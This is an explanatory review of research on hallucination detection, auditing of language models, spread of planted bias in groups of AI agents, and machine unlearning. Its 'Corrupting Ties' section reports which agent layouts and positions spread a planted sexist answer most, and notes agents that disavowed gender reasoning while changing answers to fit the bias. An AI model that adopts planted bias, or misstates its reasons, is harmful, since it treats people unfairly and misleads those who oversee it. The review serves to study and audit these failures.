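Language models can also give a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. They separated confident mistakes from answers such as "I'm not sure", and divided the confident mistakes by whether rewording the question or changing the model's settings ever produced the right answer. If neither did, they called the mistake a confabulation.

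Seven of the methods estimate uncertainty, and on average these gave their highest hallucination scores to answers in which the model expressed doubt, which readers can usually recognize without a detector. When the researchers allowed the models to say "I don't know", most confabulations turned into expressions of doubt, and confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the errors. The methods missed about half of the remaining confabulations. This group is small and results varied greatly between methods, but these are the errors that users are least likely to notice.

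Signals from inside the model detected confabulations better than the wording of its answers did. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The models read answers supplied by the researchers, and the classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with an average AUROC of 95%, while entropy was close to chance at 53%. When the team applied the main pattern from one such test to answers the model had written itself, AUROC fell to 48%, so the 95% result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in ordinary use.

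Attention can still be informative, though the evidence is indirect. Most chatbots have no separate component for reading the original text, so the translation detector would need changes to work on them. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested a different attention score, based on how strongly each word attends to itself. For the largest factual errors, its AUROC was 86% in arithmetic, 75% in history and 65% in counting. When they mixed the three subjects, the AUROC fell to 60%, because the typical score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

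They largely fixed this by comparing each answer with slightly altered versions of itself, such as the same number plus or minus one, which raised AUROC for the smallest errors to 89% on the mixed questions. But all the answers were numbers in a fixed template, and it is harder to say what a slightly altered version of a medical explanation would be.

Other studies also found that detectors' performance depends on the subject. The detector in Chundru and Biswas's *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) had an AUROC of 98% on general tasks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was 0.92 on those tasks but 0.52 on biomedical claims. Detectors in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also failed to transfer between domains. In *HalluScan* (2026), average AUROC ranged from 55% to 66%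 across three domains, and the share of answers that were hallucinations ranged from 2.5% to 93%, so a threshold that suits one domain could be useless in another. Changing the type of detector is no general solution either, because no type did best on every benchmark in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026).

The older approach of estimating uncertainty from a model's own probabilities and internal signals therefore still works well for classifiers, where it takes little computation and is hard to beat. It is much less dependable for language models, especially on confident errors and unfamiliar subjects. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest current systems, since Lee and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and the other studies mostly used smaller ones. For either kind of model, a hospital would need labelled errors from its own model and its own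 patients to set a threshold, the same burden that Granese and colleagues identified in 2021.

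## Auditing language models and groups of AI agents

An uncertainty score helps a user decide about one answer at a time, but a city that wants to put a chatbot on its website must judge in advance how the system will behave with thousands of people. The city could look up the model's score on a standard test, called a benchmark, or commission an audit, which gathers evidence to judge a particular use of the model.

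Piantanida and his co-authors argue that benchmarks cannot replace audits of large language models (LLMs). Mila's profile of him lists their position paper, "Auditing Is Not Evaluating; LLM Audit Requires Dynamic, Contextual, Budget-Aware and Reliable Evidence". Golnoosh Farnadi, who studies fairness in algorithms at McGill and Mila, is probably a co-author, since her Mila profile also lists the paper. Neither profile gives the authors' affiliations, so it is unclear whether the paper counts as ILLS research.

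### Why fixed prompts can overstate robustness

According to the paper's abstract, auditors who reuse standard evaluation tools can reach misleading conclusions. For example, a model may look robust because it was tested with static prompts rather than "adaptive, real-world interactions". A static test usually includes each question once, in one wording, whereas real users reword their questions, add irrelevant details and argue with answers they dislike.

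Suppose a chatbot answers each wording of a question correctly 95% of the time, and its errors on different wordings are independent. Its test score is 95%, but a user who tries ten wordings has a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Errors on similar wordings are rarely independent, so the real chance could be much lower. It could also be higher if the user uses each answer to choose the next wording.

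Small changes to a test seem to affect models' scores. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* reports that scores drop sharply on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, after changes that keep the meaning, such as reordering the answers or adding a distractor. Another problem is that models may have seen the test during training. In an abstract in *2026 position papers* (2026), from the leading machine learning conference ICML, Ali Al-Lawati and colleagues describe this "contamination" as widespread.

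New questions would fix contamination, but they would still test only single answers. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers limit each claim to the level at which they collected the evidence: the model, the response, the interaction or the deployed system.

### Four demands on evidence

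The abstract says little about each of the four demands, but their ordinary meanings are fairly clear:

- **Dynamic:** the auditor chooses the next question in light of earlier answers.
- **Contextual:** the tests reflect the people, rules and setting of the intended use.
- **Budget-aware:** the auditor plans around a limited number of queries, and limited time and money.
- **Reliable:** the conclusions do not depend too much on chance or on who did the audit.

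These demands can conflict. If an auditor asks 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n for n questions. If the context requires separate results for five groups of users, each group gets 60 questions and the limit for each rises to about 5%. Dynamic testing makes the calculation harder, because the 3/n limit assumes a random sample and the questions are no longer random once the auditor follows up on suspicious answers.

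### An illustration with a benefits chatbot

The proposed framework has four parts, called Auditing Scope, Interactor, Evaluator and Output. The following audit, including its numbers, is an invented example of how they could work together.

A city wants to know whether its chatbot can tell residents if they qualify for housing benefit without a caseworker checking the answer. The worst error is to tell eligible people that they do not qualify, because they may never apply. The city will accept this error in at most 2% of eligible cases, and the auditor can send 600 messages. The audit covers one exact version of the chatbot and excludes other benefits. *Audit Cards* (2025), which includes a checklist for documenting audits, recommends recording these details, along with the risks under examination and the limits on resources.

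The **Interactor** is the person or program that talks to the chatbot. It sends 300 messages as single questions, drawn at random from eligible residents' past enquiries, and the other 300 in 75 conversations of four messages each. After a right answer, the Interactor might add that the resident's working hours vary, or that a neighbour in the same position was refused.

**Evaluator.** A program compares the answers with the city's rules. Caseworkers recheck a random sample of its verdicts because automatic marking can be wrong, as Estienne and colleagues found with trivia questions.

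**Output.** The chatbot wrongly turned away 6 of the 300 residents in the random sample (2%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 4%, so the auditor cannot tell whether the chatbot meets the city's limit. In the conversations, the chatbot reversed a correct answer in 9 of 20 cases with irregular working hours (45%). The Interactor was looking for failures, so this rate cannot be applied to residents in general, but it does show a fault. The report gives the two results separately and recommends that caseworkers keep checking the answers.

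A fixed test could have produced the 2% figure but would probably have missed the fault. The auditor still had to choose how to divide the 600 messages. More conversations would have found more faults but also widened the interval.

### How different is an audit from an evaluation?

The paper's title conflicts with a common definition of auditing. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, define auditing as "the process of evaluating the properties of a system", often against set criteria, which makes every audit an evaluation. The title makes more sense if it means that an evaluation alone is not enough for an audit.

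*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, which draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a review of over 400 audit tools, provides some support for this weaker claim. It finds that the tools concentrate on evaluation and neglect other needs, such as discovering harms and communicating the results.

In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues define auditing more broadly, as one of several governance mechanisms for ensuring and demonstrating that models are legal, ethical and technically robust. They propose three kinds of audit: governance audits of the company that provides a model, audits of the model itself, and audits of the products built on it.

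Piantanida's framework fits models and products well, but it is hard to see how an Interactor would audit a company. Sending the chatbot 600 messages may not reveal that its supplier ignores complaints or changes the model without testing it. An auditor would need documents and interviews. Mökander and colleagues also discuss independent third-party audits, but none of the framework's four parts obviously covers who appoints or pays the auditor. The framework is therefore better seen as a method for the technical part of an audit.

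### The case for fixed benchmarks

The advantages of fixed benchmarks are that every model gets the same questions, marking usually takes little work, and anyone can repeat the test. To compare ten chatbots, the auditor in the illustration would need 6,000 messages and a lot of caseworkers' time, and the adaptive conversations would differ for each chatbot. Al-Lawati and colleagues are concerned about contamination, but they call benchmarks "critical for reproducible, reliable and discriminative evaluation" and want to keep them while making them harder to learn from.

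Adaptive audits have their own problems with repeatability. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) studies AI models that audit other models. According to its subtitle, the results can depend on the context given to the auditor. Two careful auditors with different background material might therefore report different faults in the same chatbot.

Benchmark results are also less comparable and repeatable than they look. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that choices about how to run a test can change which model ranks first. A company can alter a model it offers online, so the same prompts and code may give different results later. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes tracking these changes with a small set of repeated checks.

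The position paper calls for budget-aware evidence, which partly answers the objection about cost, and for reliability, which at least recognises the problem of repeatability. Its abstract does not address comparability. In another of the ICML abstracts, on clinical AI, Haoran Zhang and colleagues offer a sensible compromise, which is to use benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify deploying them. They point out that many clinical AI systems with strong test results failed in practice, while some with modest scores helped patients.

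### Planting bias in a group of agents

An auditor also has to decide how much of a system to test. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) planted biased answers in groups of five AI agents and traced the effects. The agents in each group were copies of one model and had the same task and information. The researchers used five models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families.

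The agents answered one of three yes-or-no questions about a person:

- Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? (the Adult dataset)
- Will this person reoffend within two years? (COMPAS)
- Will this patient return to hospital within 30 days? (Diabetes)

Each dataset had 1,000 cases, split equally between men and women and between correct answers of "yes" and "no". The planted answer was always "yes" for a man and "no" for a woman, with an openly sexist justification. This did not always disadvantage women, since "yes" in COMPAS means predicting that the man will reoffend.

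The agents exchanged answers and short justifications in five layouts:

| Layout | What each agent sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | the other four agents' answers, over three rounds | majority vote |
| Mesh | three other agents' answers, over three rounds | majority vote |
| Star | a central agent exchanges answers with four others | central agent |
| Chain | only the previous agent's answer | last agent |
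| Cycle | as in the chain, but the last agent reports back to the first | first agent |

The team ran every group with and without the planted answers. *Total decision divergence* is the share of later decisions that changed, averaged over the agents that the planted answer could affect. *Total bias adoption* is the share that moved towards the planted answer minus the share that moved away. If 15% of decisions moved towards it and 5% moved away, divergence would be 20% and adoption 10%. A third measure, *system decision divergence*, counts only changes to the group's final decision.

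The layout made a large difference for Qwen3-8B, the model that most clearly adopted the bias. The researchers measured fairness as the gap between men and women in how often the group correctly answered "yes". One planted answer increased this gap by up to 70 percentage points in the chain and 61 in the cycle. In the fully connected layout, the largest increase was 25 points, which required planted answers from four of the five agents.

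The biased agent's position also mattered. In the star, a planted answer from the central agent changed about 27% of the other agents' decisions and 22% of its own final decisions. Planting answers in one to three of the four outer agents changed almost nothing, while planting them in all four changed about 13.5% of the central agent's decisions. In the chain, bias closer to the end generally did more damage, probably because fewer agents were left to correct it.

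Testing one agent on its own would miss these differences, since the agents were identical in every layout. Testing only the group's fairness could also mislead. In the chain, planting an answer in the fourth agent changed up to 20% of final decisions with Gemma-4-12B, but the group still looked fair because the changes affected men and women similarly or cancelled out. Majority voting hid other changes. In one mesh test with Qwen3-8B, 10% of the agents' decisions changed but only 5% of the group's did.

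Reading the agents' justifications wouldn't solve the problem either. Some Qwen3-8B agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender and still changed a correct answer to one that fit the bias. For women, they dismissed evidence such as education and capital gains that they had previously found sufficient.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of layout, because an agent in the chain sees only the planted answer and has made no decision of its own, while an agent in the fully connected group usually sees other opinions and has already answered once. Much of the difference may arise because other opinions dilute the planted answer and agents stick to their own first answers. Chataigner and colleagues suggest having agents make independent first decisions as a safeguard, which an organisation could try without changing the layout.

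Some models also changed their decisions between runs without a planted answer, so only the divergence above that level counts as an effect of the bias. The groups were small and identical, the models had at most 35 billion parameters, and real bias is seldom as blunt as a planted answer. According to their ICML abstract, Divya Sharma and colleagues simulated a more realistic setting, a liver transplant committee of specialised agents. They found that agents disadvantaged some patients by relying on details such as insurance type and education, and the abstract does not mention planted answers.

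*Corrupting Ties* is a collaboration between ILLS and other institutions. Chataigner and Piantanida list ILLS as an affiliation, while Arzaghi, Florian Carichon and Farnadi list Mila with HEC Montréal or McGill.

### Testing whether a classifier has forgotten

Even if thorough testing shows that an image classifier never outputs a forgotten category, the classifier may still be easy to retrain to recognise it. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) test for this by retraining the classifier on artificial points, using real images only to measure the result.

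Their Relearning Score (RS) combines two quantities. R_f is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten category, and R_r is one minus any loss of accuracy on the others:

RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

If accuracy on the forgotten category rises by 60 percentage points and accuracy on the others falls by 10, RS is about 0.72. A high score means the category is easy to recover, but this does not prove that the model remembered it, because a good image classifier may learn a new category easily. The researchers therefore also tested a control, a model trained from scratch without the category, and subtracted its score.

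They applied the test to ten unlearning methods. The table shows four of them on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Accuracy is the average on the forgotten category over ten trials, one for each category. The last two columns give the highest value in any trial.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Highest RS | Largest excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
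| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Control | 0.0% | 32.7% | 0.69 | – |

Bad Teacher and DELETE left the category almost fully recoverable, although their accuracy on it had been close to zero. The evidence against SCRUB is much weaker, because the control recovered about as well even though it was never trained on the category. The last column makes the methods look somewhat worse than they are, since the largest of ten differences will often be positive by chance.

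One number in the paper seems to be wrong. For one category, Negative Gradient+ went from 0.1% to 11.0% accuracy with a reported RS of 0.11, but the formula gives about 0.20 if the other categories lost no accuracy. This doesn't affect the main result, which is based on much larger differences.

All three researchers list ILLS as an affiliation, so this experiment is more clearly attributable to the lab than the other one. The test needs access to the model's internal weights, so the city's auditor could not run it on a chatbot that can be reached only by sending messages. It also covers only image classifiers, and failure to recover a category does not show that the category is gone. After DELETE was used to remove five categories at once from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the test recovered none of them, but a rival method that uses a few real examples brought accuracy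 on them back to 39%.
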